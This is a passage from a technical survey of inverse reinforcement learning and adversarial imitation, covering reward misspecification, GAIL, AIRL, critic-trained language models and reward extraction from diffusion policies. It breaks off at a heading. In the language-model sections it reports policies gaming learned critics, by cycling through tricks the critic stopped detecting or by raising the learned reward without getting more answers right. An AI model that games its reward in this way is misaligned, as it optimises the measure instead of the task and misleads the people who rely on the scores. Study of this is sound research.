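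These standards are all-or-nothing, so they cannot distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a terrible one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace them with the 0-to-1 distance between rewards described earlier, and conclude that very mild misspecification can still lead to very large errors. For example, if an expert choosing between actions A and B picks A 50.1% of the time, the learner infers that A is better, but if a slight bias lowers that to 49.9%, it infers that B is better. Small changes also matter when the expert almost always picks A. Going from 99.9% to 99.999% raises the inferred reward gap between A and B from 6.9 to 11.5.

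### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find a case where a small error in the model of the expert causes a large error in the inferred reward, but they argue that this case is unlikely to arise. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

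Their negative result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of recordings and any assumed model, they construct an expert who behaves almost identically to the model in every state, yet whose true reward differs from the inferred one by more than half the maximum possible error. They do this by adding very narrow spikes of probability at the exact actions in the recordings, and only under the true reward. The spikes barely change the policy overall, but they determine which reward makes the recordings most likely. There is no reason to expect a natural bias to favour exactly the actions that happened to be recorded.

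The positive result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in θ. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has fallen out of favour must not come back into favour. Under that condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)],

where θ̃ and θ* are the inferred and true parameters, π̃ and π* are the assumed and actual policies, and c measures the strength of the concavity. The KL divergence measures how badly the assumed model predicts the expert's actions. A better model of the expert therefore gives a tighter limit on the reward error.

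Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With two actions, R_max = 1, a true factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.91, this comes to about 4.4. A model that predicts the expert by tossing a coin never has a divergence above ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the bound is too loose to be useful here. It does guarantee that the divergence vanishes as the assumed factor approaches the true one.

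The experiments are more encouraging than the constants. In three small grid worlds, simulated experts either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In the game Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues also used recordings of ten people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. In every case, the reward error shrank as the assumed model came closer to the expert's behaviour. But each experiment had only one number to infer, the value of the goal in the grid worlds and the position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander.

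Hong and colleagues assume that a unique reward fits the data best, which excludes potential shaping. This restriction explains much of their disagreement with Skalse and Abate, who allow potential shaping and find that it causes much of the error when the discount factor is wrong. The two papers also measure error differently. If the frequency with which the expert chooses one of two options drops from 50.1% to 49.9%, the inferred difference in reward between them moves from +0.004 to −0.004. This is a tiny change by Hong and colleagues' measure but a complete reversal by Skalse and Abate's. An assistant using the reversed reward would choose wrongly every time, but would lose only 0.004 in reward with each choice.

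Both results can therefore be true, and the hopeful one applies best when a few numbers describe the reward and outside knowledge determines the rest. It offers little reassurance for a flexible neural-network reward. Villin and colleagues describe another favourable condition, in which a single, slightly wrong reward explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert performs.

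### Separating preferences from biases

An obvious solution is to infer the expert's biases along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone does not allow this. They split the expert into a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the expert's rationality and biases. The recordings reveal only the result, p(R) = π. In the original corridor, all of these pairs produce a robot that presses "right":

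- a competent planner, with a reward for reaching cell 5;
- a planner that always does the worst thing it can, with a penalty for reaching cell 5;
- a planner that looks one step ahead, with a reward for each press of "right";
- a planner that presses "right" whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0.

If the planner can be anything, every possible reward fits the expert's behavior. For any policy an assistant adopts, its shortfall under some compatible reward is at least half the worst possible shortfall. Observing the expert in more environments does not fix this, because a planner can specify what the expert does in each of them.

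When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward. Such a program needs only a short addition to output the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But describing a planner that ignores its reward takes only the policy plus a line or two, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. Two minus signs turn a competent planner with the right reward into a perverse planner with the opposite reward, so those two pairs are about equally simple.

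A realistic description of a person is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The claim that it is longer is a conjecture, but the point about the minus signs doesn't depend on it. The overall argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right answer is a single character.

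In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. The call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would help us tell which reward she has, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

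Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot be learned from observation. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises work on imperfect demonstrators for assuming that errors are temporary and disappear with more data, and first examines whether the bias can be identified from behaviour at all.

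Shah and colleagues tested how well a learner can infer rewards from modest assumptions about how the expert plans. They simulated twelve experts, including short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones, in random 14 × 14 grids, and trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that an expert plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also assumed that the learner knows the reward in some of the tasks, and in the other, that the expert is close to optimal. In the second version, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

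They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner could earn with it. With known rewards in some tasks, the average was 89.5% of the maximum, and with the near-optimal start it was 86.4%. The same network trained to imitate a fixed Boltzmann expert reached 79.7%, and one trained to imitate a fixed optimal expert reached 67.0%. Learning the biases therefore helped, but the network was only an approximate planner. The results for the expert with no biases show what that cost:

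| Planner used to infer the reward | True reward earned | Expert actions predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network, some rewards known | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the gain from learning biases. Their results support this for the six experts that made no random errors. But across all twelve experts, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, because it did very badly with several of those that made random errors.

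The bottom row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because selecting a method by how well it predicts actions would have produced the worst reward in the table. Without the push towards optimality, the network predicted the expert's actions best but inferred an almost worthless reward. The exact planner did the reverse, partly because many states have several equally good actions, so a planner can choose well without matching the expert.

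All the experts in this study were simulated, and each planned in a fixed way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that other methods for learning human errors also assume a fixed policy. It instead studies a person who is still learning.

### Why a perfect fit does not confirm the model

A learner can fit the expert's behavior perfectly without a flexible planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds a method on the fact that the maximum causal entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action some probability. The logarithm of the expert's policy, which the previous section derived as a compatible reward, always gives a perfect fit, even if the expert is short-sighted, superstitious or inattentive.

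The method turns this into an advantage by separating the behaviour, which the data determine, from the choice among compatible rewards, which they don't. The researcher picks a reference policy μ and states its average reward in each state, g(s). Fixing the reward of one reference action, as in the previous section, is a special case. With λ = 1, the rest takes three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, and take the logarithm u(s, a) of its predicted probabilities.
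2. Solve Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γE[Σ_b μ(b | s′)Q(s′, b)] by repeated regression, using the current estimate of Q on the right-hand side to compute the next one.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s)Q(s, b) + g(s).

In the single 80/20 choice, nothing follows the action, so Q is the log-probability, −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B. If the researcher sets the reward of B to 0, the reward of A is 1.39. Setting the average of the two rewards to 0 instead gives 0.69 for A and −0.69 for B.

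The method is practical because standard tools handle every step and it does not require solving a new reinforcement-learning problem each time the reward changes. A simulation with a known reward compared it with an earlier method that relied on a single reference action. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, the mean squared error was 0.91, against 2.60 for the earlier method. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, the difference was small (0.60 against 0.70). The error bound gets worse when the expert is nearly deterministic, because the logarithm magnifies small errors in the probabilities of rare actions. The bound also holds only if the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model. Otherwise, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the expert's.

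A second environment can help test the model, because the same reward must then explain two policies. Suppose the corridor expert presses "right" out of habit and keeps doing so after someone swaps the buttons. No reward that depends only on the cells explains both sets of recordings, so the researcher can detect the habit. But a reward for pressing "right" explains both perfectly, by treating the habit as a preference for that button. The test works only if the researcher has already ruled out such a reward, which the recordings can't justify.

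## Fitting a reward by contrasting the expert with a learner

In the loop described earlier, each new reward must give the expert a higher score than it gives the current learner, and the loop ends when the two behave alike.

Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories already worked this way in 2000. It kept a list of policies, starting with a random one. In each round it chose the reward weights that put the expert furthest ahead of the policies on the list, found the best policy for those weights, and added it to the list. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 version compared feature totals and stopped when no allowed weights put the expert more than ε ahead of every policy on the list. At that point, some mixture of the policies matches the expert's totals to within ε.

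### The maximum-entropy update

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical fit. In their model, called maximum-entropy IRL, a trajectory τ becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward R(τ) rises:

p(τ) = P(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z.

Here P(τ) is the environment's contribution (the chance of the starting state and of each transition), and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Fitting means adjusting the reward's parameters θ until the demonstrations are as likely as possible.

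Fu and colleagues derive the update from the log-probability of a demonstration, log P(τ) + R(τ) − log Z. The first term does not depend on θ. The gradient of log Z is the average gradient of R over the trajectories that the model itself would produce. The gradient of the average log-probability is therefore

E_expert[∇R(τ)] − E_model[∇R(τ)].

The learner is a policy that follows the current model. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(τ) = w·φ(τ), then ∇R(τ) is φ(τ). Each update changes a feature's weight by the expert's average total for that feature minus the learner's, so the weight increases when the expert collects more of the feature than the learner does.

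Suppose an expert takes road A on 80% of trips and road B on the rest, and the only feature is 1 for road A and 0 for road B. With w = 0, the model takes road A half the time, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a step size of 1, w becomes 0.3, the model takes road A 57% of the time, and the next gradient is 0.23. The updates shrink as w approaches ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where the model takes road A 80% of the time, as the expert does.

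When actions have random results, weighting whole trajectories like this overstates the probability of lucky outcomes. Later versions avoid this by assuming the maximum causal entropy expert, and their update is still a difference between two averages.

Computing the learner's average exactly would require training the learner fully in every round. Later methods train the learner only a little between reward updates and use its trajectories to approximate the average.

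### A classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants to imitate should learn a reward at all. Their method, GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The classifier in GAIL, called the discriminator, takes a state and an action and outputs a number D between 0 and 1. (Ho and Ermon's D is high for the learner. The version here is reversed, so that high means expert.) The loop is:

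1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D moves towards 1 on the expert's state-action pairs and towards 0 on the learner's.
3. Turn D into a reward and take one reinforcement-learning step on the policy, limited in size so that a noisy estimate cannot change the policy too much.
4. Return to step 1.

The ideal discriminator has a simple formula. Let ρE(s, a) be the expert's visit rate, the share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less, and let ρπ(s, a) be the learner's. For each pair, the discriminator's training objective is

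ρE log D + ρπ log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρE/D = ρπ/(1 − D), so

D = ρE / (ρE + ρπ) and D/(1 − D) = ρE/ρπ.

Classifiers are useful here because, by the second equation, they estimate a ratio of visit rates without estimating either rate. Current methods still rely on this, including *DexDICE* (2026), which learns from fixed datasets. There are several ways to turn D into a reward, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) matches each common choice to a different measure of the distance between the two sets of visit rates. Three of these choices appear below, with natural logarithms.

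| Expert's rate | Learner's rate | D | log(D/(1 − D)) | −log(1 − D) | log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.61 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

All three reward the learner most for doing what it does too rarely.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on known rewards. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on one task, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target.

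Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL can learn from as few as 200 expert transitions but may need up to 25 million of the learner's own. They cut the number of learner transitions needed by an average factor of 10 by reusing earlier ones.

### Why the final discriminator can be blank

Once the learner matches the expert, ρE = ρπ and D is 0.5 for every pair that either of them visits. The reward log(D/(1 − D)) is then 0 for all these pairs, and the other two rewards in the table are constants. Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward, because after perfect training it would no longer distinguish one pair from another.

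Maximum-entropy IRL also ends with no difference between expert and learner, but it keeps its reward. In the road example, the gradient falls to 0 while w stays at 1.39, because w is where the differences from all the earlier rounds have accumulated. GAIL uses only the current difference as its reward and accumulates its updates in the policy, so the policy contains what GAIL learned about the task when training ends.

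In practice, training stops before the learner matches the expert perfectly, so a saved discriminator rarely outputs exactly 0.5 everywhere. The remaining differences reflect the learner's last mistakes. Suppose the corridor robot has learned to walk to cell 5 but still presses "left" in cell 2 about once in a hundred visits. The discriminator assigns a low value to "left" in cell 2 and about 0.5 to every press of "right". With the log(D/(1 − D)) reward, a new robot trained from scratch has a reason to avoid pressing "left" in cell 2 but none to go to cell 5.

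A discriminator saved early in training is more informative, but what it rewards depends on the learner it was trained against. If an expert driver and an untrained learner both stay on the road, staying on the road earns 0, however much the expert cares about it. In situations neither visits, the ideal formula is 0/0, so the network's output is only extrapolation. Newer discriminators built on generative models also have this weakness. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* that theirs can extrapolate poorly when the policy drifts far from the demonstrations.

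### Separating the goal from the shaping

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method behind the ant experiment, changes the discriminator so that a reward survives training. It uses

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is the function being learned and π(a | s) is the learner's own probability of the action, which the program can look up. Because the formula already accounts for the learner, f does not have to keep track of it. When the learner matches the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now means that exp(f) = π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's policy.

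That is only a small improvement on a flat reward, because this is the reward that fits any expert and teaches no more than cloning does. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The second part has the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. Because h can account for the shaping, g can represent the goal. After training, the user keeps g and discards h. In the ideal case, g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the expert's value function plus a constant.

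The ideal case has several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- Each action has a fixed result.
- The states are linked. Two states count as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect every state to every other.
- The expert fits the maximum causal entropy model, and training reaches the optimum.

As with Kang's criterion, the corridor passes the linking condition and the ring of six cells fails it.

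In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state carried a reward, AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward. When g could also depend on the action, the learned g included the shaping. After the experimenters changed the dynamics, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on the other reward did only slightly better than random. The result was the same in a simulated maze, where the experimenters moved the opening in a wall from one side to the other. Of the AIRL versions, just the one with a state-only reward reliably found the new route. Learners trained on action-dependent rewards took the old path, which was now blocked.

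None of this shows up in an ordinary imitation test. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643, while on the intact ant AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL 1,359. Fu and colleagues call the difference between the methods negligible. The state-only version was designed to produce rewards that transfer, and its rewards did transfer, but it imitated worst of the three on both robots, scoring only 892 on Half-Cheetah, so anyone choosing a method by imitation score would have rejected it.

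### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

When a task can end, the constant that AIRL leaves undetermined can matter, and so can the formula that turns D into a reward. In every row of the table above, −log(1 − D) is positive and log D is negative. Each extra step therefore raises the learner's total reward under −log(1 − D), which favors keeping the episode going, and lowers it under log D, which favors ending the episode.

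Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-state example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator for these two policies outputs 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With the reward −log(1 − D) and γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the detour has 2.44, so reinforcement learning would favour the detour.

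A better discriminator does not fix this. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes an oracle that gives a fixed positive reward for the expert's action and 0 for anything else. In the corridor, the oracle gives 1 for each "right" and 0 for each "left". With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal earns 3.44, while walking to cell 4 and then stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever earns 6.16.

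The negative reward fails on tasks where the learner must keep going. Suppose a learner balances a pole as well as the expert. D is then 0.5 at every step, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted sum of the reward log D approaches about −69 over a long episode. If the learner instead drops the pole on the first step and the episode ends, its total is about −4.6 even if the discriminator gives that step a D of 0.01, so the reward favors dropping the pole.

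AIRL's reward, log(D/(1 − D)), can take either sign, but most rewards are negative early in training because the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners then often end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

Their remedy is to continue each recording in a special "finished" state after the episode ends and have the discriminator learn a reward for that state, instead of treating the end as worth 0. If the expert finishes sooner than the learner, the expert spends more time in the finished state, so that state gets a positive reward and the learner has an incentive to reach it.

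This bias also makes it harder to judge learned rewards by benchmark scores. Many standard benchmarks give the agent a bonus for every step it stays upright, and Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning algorithm can often solve such a task with any strictly positive reward. An agent may therefore score well because the reward formula always gives positive values, with little help from the demonstrations.

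### Imitation as a game

If the reward changes every round and can end up flat, it may seem odd that these methods imitate so well. The explanation is that they do not need to find the right reward. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire described the procedure in 2007 as a game between two players. One picks a reward r from some class of rewards, trying to make the learner look bad next to the expert, and the other picks the policy π:

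min over π, max over r: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r),

where J(π, r) is the expected return of π under r. If the true reward is somewhere in the class, the learner's shortfall under it cannot exceed the largest shortfall in the class. This extends Abbeel and Ng's guarantee from weighted sums of features to any class of rewards.

The reward that the first player chooses in a round can be quite misleading about what the expert wants. Suppose an expert driver totals 5 on speed and 3 on following distance, and the learner totals 4 and 3.5. Among weight vectors of length at most 1, about (0.89, −0.45) puts the learner furthest behind the expert, with a shortfall of 1.12. This reward penalises following distance only because the learner keeps more distance than the expert does. The expert may still care a great deal about keeping a safe distance.

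If the class of rewards is too small to contain anything like the true reward, Ho and Ermon warn, a learner that beats the expert on every reward in it may still do badly at the task. In their experiments, two methods limited to weighted sums of features did worse on the ant task than choosing actions at random. But if the class contains every possible reward, the learner has to match the expert's visit rates exactly, so with a finite set of recordings it could never do anything they happen to leave out. GAIL allows very flexible rewards but penalises extreme ones.

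Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, extend the game to learners that cannot copy the expert even in principle, such as a humanoid robot that can't jump as high as the basketball player it is imitating. Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between a small update to a classifier-like reward and a round of policy training. It saves practice by starting the learner in states taken from the demonstrations or from other recordings, so that the learner doesn't have to find those states by itself. With unlimited expert data, the average policy it produces falls short of the expert's return by at most

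Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R| / n).

H is the number of steps in the task, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The first term reflects the learner's limits. Roughly, ε_Π is the largest gap, over all rewards in the class, between the best possible improvement to a policy and the best improvement available to this learner. The second term comes from the policy training error ε. The third shrinks with the number of rounds n and grows slowly with the number of rewards |R| in the class. With a million candidate rewards, 100 steps and 10,000 rounds, the third term is only about 3.7 out of a maximum return of 100. The bound holds provided the true reward is among the candidates, even if the algorithm never identifies it.

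When the learner cannot copy the expert, some differences between them are permanent, so the discriminator's output never becomes constant. This doesn't make the discriminator a better description of the goal. For example, a discriminator that compares a person with a shorter-limbed robot can keep D near 1 for the person based on posture alone.

### Training language models against a critic

The same contrast works on written answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce expert answers word by word, is a form of behavioural cloning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents an adversarial alternative, in which a reward is trained to separate expert answers from the model's own and the policy is trained to close the gap between them.

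Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the update for a model that maximises reward r while staying close to a reference model. The probability of answer a to question q is then proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r(a, q)/β), where β sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. The gradient for the reward's parameters is

(1/β) × (E_expert[∇r] − E_policy[∇r]),

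which is the maximum-entropy update again. Adding a number to the reward of every answer to one question changes nothing, so the demonstrations can only determine how answers to the same question compare.

Their method, RARO, makes that comparison directly, using one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic then reasons about this answer and the expert's, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for picking correctly, the policy receives 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer, and both receive something in between for a tie.

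The tie option deals with the flat-discriminator problem. In an earlier design, the critic judged one answer at a time. Once the policy's answers were as good as the expert's, the critic could only guess, so the policy's reward was just noise. When the critic compares two equally good answers, guessing earns it 0.5 on average. If declaring a tie earns 0.55, the critic does best to declare a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%.

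RARO's demonstrations contain answers but no reasoning. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. For these two tasks, the table gives the percentage of correct answers. For poetry, it gives how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the expert's.

| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
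|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion parameters | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none available |

On DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without the tie option, to 36.9% when the critic was given one answer at a time, and to 35.9% when it did not reason before deciding. The largest drop, to 35.4%, came from removing the store of old answers used to keep training the critic. Without it, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones after the critic had lost the ability to detect them.

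The trained critic contains some reusable knowledge. When it judged a knockout tournament between 16 answers from the policy, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. However, Cai and colleagues report that the critic may prefer vastly different answers at different points in training, and that even its written explanations do not yield a compact, stable set of criteria. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know what the expert was aiming at, though it hardly matters if the goal is better poems.

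*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, a method for learning a reward that can be kept after training. R-AIRL learns from written-out reasoning and scores it at the last token (a word or word fragment), at every fifteenth token, or at every token. It uses AIRL's log(D/(1 − D)), but D comes from an ordinary classifier that does not use the learner's probability or the split into g and h. AIRL's recovery theorem therefore does not apply.

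R-AIRL mainly changes which texts the classifier contrasts. A classifier trained to separate all expert texts from all policy texts could succeed by recognising writing style. In R-AIRL, the positives are the expert's reasoning plus any policy reasoning that reaches the expert's answer. The negatives are policy reasoning that reaches a different answer, plus expert reasoning with errors inserted. Even if the policy always agreed with the expert, the classifier would still have the inserted errors to detect. The drawback is that much of the signal now comes from comparing final answers, which is close to having an answer checker on arithmetic problems where the expert's answer is correct.

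Fanconi and colleagues tested R-AIRL with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on grade-school arithmetic, medical questions and a broad science exam. With the best scoring interval for each case, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in 7 of the 9 combinations of model and task. The interval mattered a lot. With one model on arithmetic, R-AIRL reached 85.8% when it scored only the last token but 38.4% when it scored every token, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning.

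They also used the reward to pick the best of 16 attempts, which beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the policy that had reached only 38.4%, which still left it far behind the better-trained policy's 85.8%. More impressively, rewards trained with other models or on other tasks improved the choice among a fine-tuned model's answers in all 18 combinations tested, by up to 13 points.

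In a third test, they inserted one error into a correct piece of reasoning and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. This located up to 86.1% of errors to within 7 tokens, but the reasoning was divided into 15-token blocks, so chance alone would give about 56%. The stricter test, with a score for every token, is more convincing because the best model located 65.8% of errors to within one token, against about 12% by chance. The classifier was also trained on inserted errors, so it probably does better on this test than it would on mistakes that models make on their own.

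Other recent work limits what the discriminator evaluates. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps an automatic check for correctness and adds a discriminator, trained on human demonstrations, to evaluate qualities that the check does not cover. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) restricts the discriminator to named features of a response so that people can inspect it.

During some R-AIRL runs, especially those that scored every token, the learned reward rose while the share of correct answers did not. The classifier's accuracy could also fall towards 50%. In theory, this shows that the learner matches the expert, but it can also happen when the policy exploits flaws in the classifier. Fanconi and colleagues could distinguish these cases only by checking answers to questions held back from training.

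## Extracting a reward from a generative model

Adversarial methods learn a reward by comparing the expert with a learner that keeps changing. A good enough model of the expert may make the learner unnecessary, because under the maximum causal entropy model the expert's policy contains information about the reward. Many roboticists now fit diffusion models to their demonstrations, and several recent methods try to extract a reward from these models.

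### Diffusion models and their scores

A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to remove noise. To train one on demonstrations, a programmer adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains a network to predict the noise from the noisy action, the state and the noise level. To choose an action, the trained model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. Such a model can represent several good ways of doing the same thing. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a policy that predicts the average action steers into the obstacle, while a diffusion policy passes it on one side or the other.

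The network's predictions also reveal the gradient of the log-probability, ∇ₐ log π(a | s), which researchers call the score function (it has nothing to do with test scores). It is an arrow at each possible action, pointing towards actions that the expert is more likely to take. If the noisy action is ã = a + σε, where ε is standard random noise and σ sets its size, the score at ã is

−E[ε | ã]/σ.

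Suppose the expert always turns the wheel by exactly 2 degrees and σ = 0.5. A noisy action of 3 must contain noise ε = 2, so the score is −4, which points back towards 2. This is the score of the expert's actions after noise is added, so it approximates the expert's own score only when the noise is small.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, connect the score to the expert's preferences by assuming a maximum causal entropy expert. Its policy satisfies

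log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ,

where Q is the soft Q-function, V the soft value and λ the temperature. V(s) does not depend on the action, so it disappears when we take the gradient with respect to a:

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = ∇ₐQ(s, a)/λ.

A trained diffusion policy therefore provides the gradient of the expert's soft Q-function without adversarial training. The identity holds only for continuous actions, such as steering angles or joint movements, because the gradient is undefined for discrete choices such as "left" and "right".

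As in the earlier models, an unsteady expert looks like one who cares less about errors. If two drivers both aim for 2 degrees, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 degrees, the second driver's score is 25 times as steep. At the same assumed temperature, the inferred reward therefore penalizes an error of a given size 25 times as much for the second driver.

### What integration leaves out

Adding up the slopes recovers Q within a state, apart from an unknown constant c(s). Suppose a robot arm has two positions, with Q = 10 − (a − 1)² in the first and Q = 2 − (a − 3)² in the second. The slopes are −2(a − 1) and −2(a − 3), which don't contain the 10 or the 2. The method can therefore find the best action in each position, but it cannot determine that the first position is better. Ji and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of learning from demonstrations.

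The ranking within a state is exact only if the score is exact. Ji and colleagues prove that if the score is off by at most η everywhere, the estimated difference between two actions (in units of λ) is off by at most η times the distance between them. They call this uniform accuracy a mild assumption because neural networks with bounded weights change smoothly, but a smooth function can still be wrong, especially in the gaps between actions in the data.

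For example, suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left, at −1, on 80% of trips and on the right, at 1, on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each side. With λ = 1, the left route's reward should be higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. But near either route, the arrows look the same as they would for an expert who splits trips evenly. The arrows differ only in where they switch from pointing left to pointing right in the middle, which is at 0.007 for the 80/20 expert and at 0 for the other. Both points are about ten standard deviations from either route, so the recordings contain practically no actions there. Adding more noise would blur the two routes together and make the split visible, but the score would then describe the blurred actions.

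### EnergyFlow's scalar energy

An ordinary diffusion policy outputs an arrow directly, and nothing ensures that its arrows are the slopes of any function. Suppose an action has two components, x and y, and the network outputs the arrow (−y, x). These arrows circulate anticlockwise around (0, 0). Following them a quarter of the way round the unit circle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), gives an improvement of about 1.57. Following them all the way back to (1, 0) gives an improvement of about 6.28, so the action would be better than itself. Similarly, for three actions spaced around the circle, the second would be better than the first, the third better than the second, and the first better than the third, a cycle of preferences that no reward can produce.

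EnergyFlow, the method of Ji and colleagues, rules them out by design. Its network outputs a single number, the energy E(s, a), and the program obtains the arrows by differentiating it:

score = −∇ₐE(s, a), so E(s, a) = −Q(s, a)/λ + c(s).

Low energy means a good action. Training adjusts the energy function until its gradient predicts the noise, and the trained network can then be used both as a policy and as a source of reward.

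Ji and colleagues argue that this restriction also helps the model generalise. Their bound on the complexity of unrestricted arrow fields grows with the square root of the number of action components d, while their bound for slopes of an energy has no explicit d. But the second bound includes a measure of how sharply the network's internal features change, which can also grow with d, so the comparison is less clear-cut than it looks.

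Used as a policy, EnergyFlow averaged 93.8% success on five tasks from RoboMimic, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, compared with 91.2% for a standard diffusion policy. On five tasks from Meta-World, a similar set, it averaged 92.5% against 90.7%. Its largest gain on RoboMimic was on the hardest task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, where success rose from 77.2% to 84.2%. In all these tests the robot takes actions generated by the model, and no new agent optimises a reward. The results are evidence that the energy helps to imitate the expert, but they would be the same whatever the constants c(s) were.

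### Why the raw energy stalled

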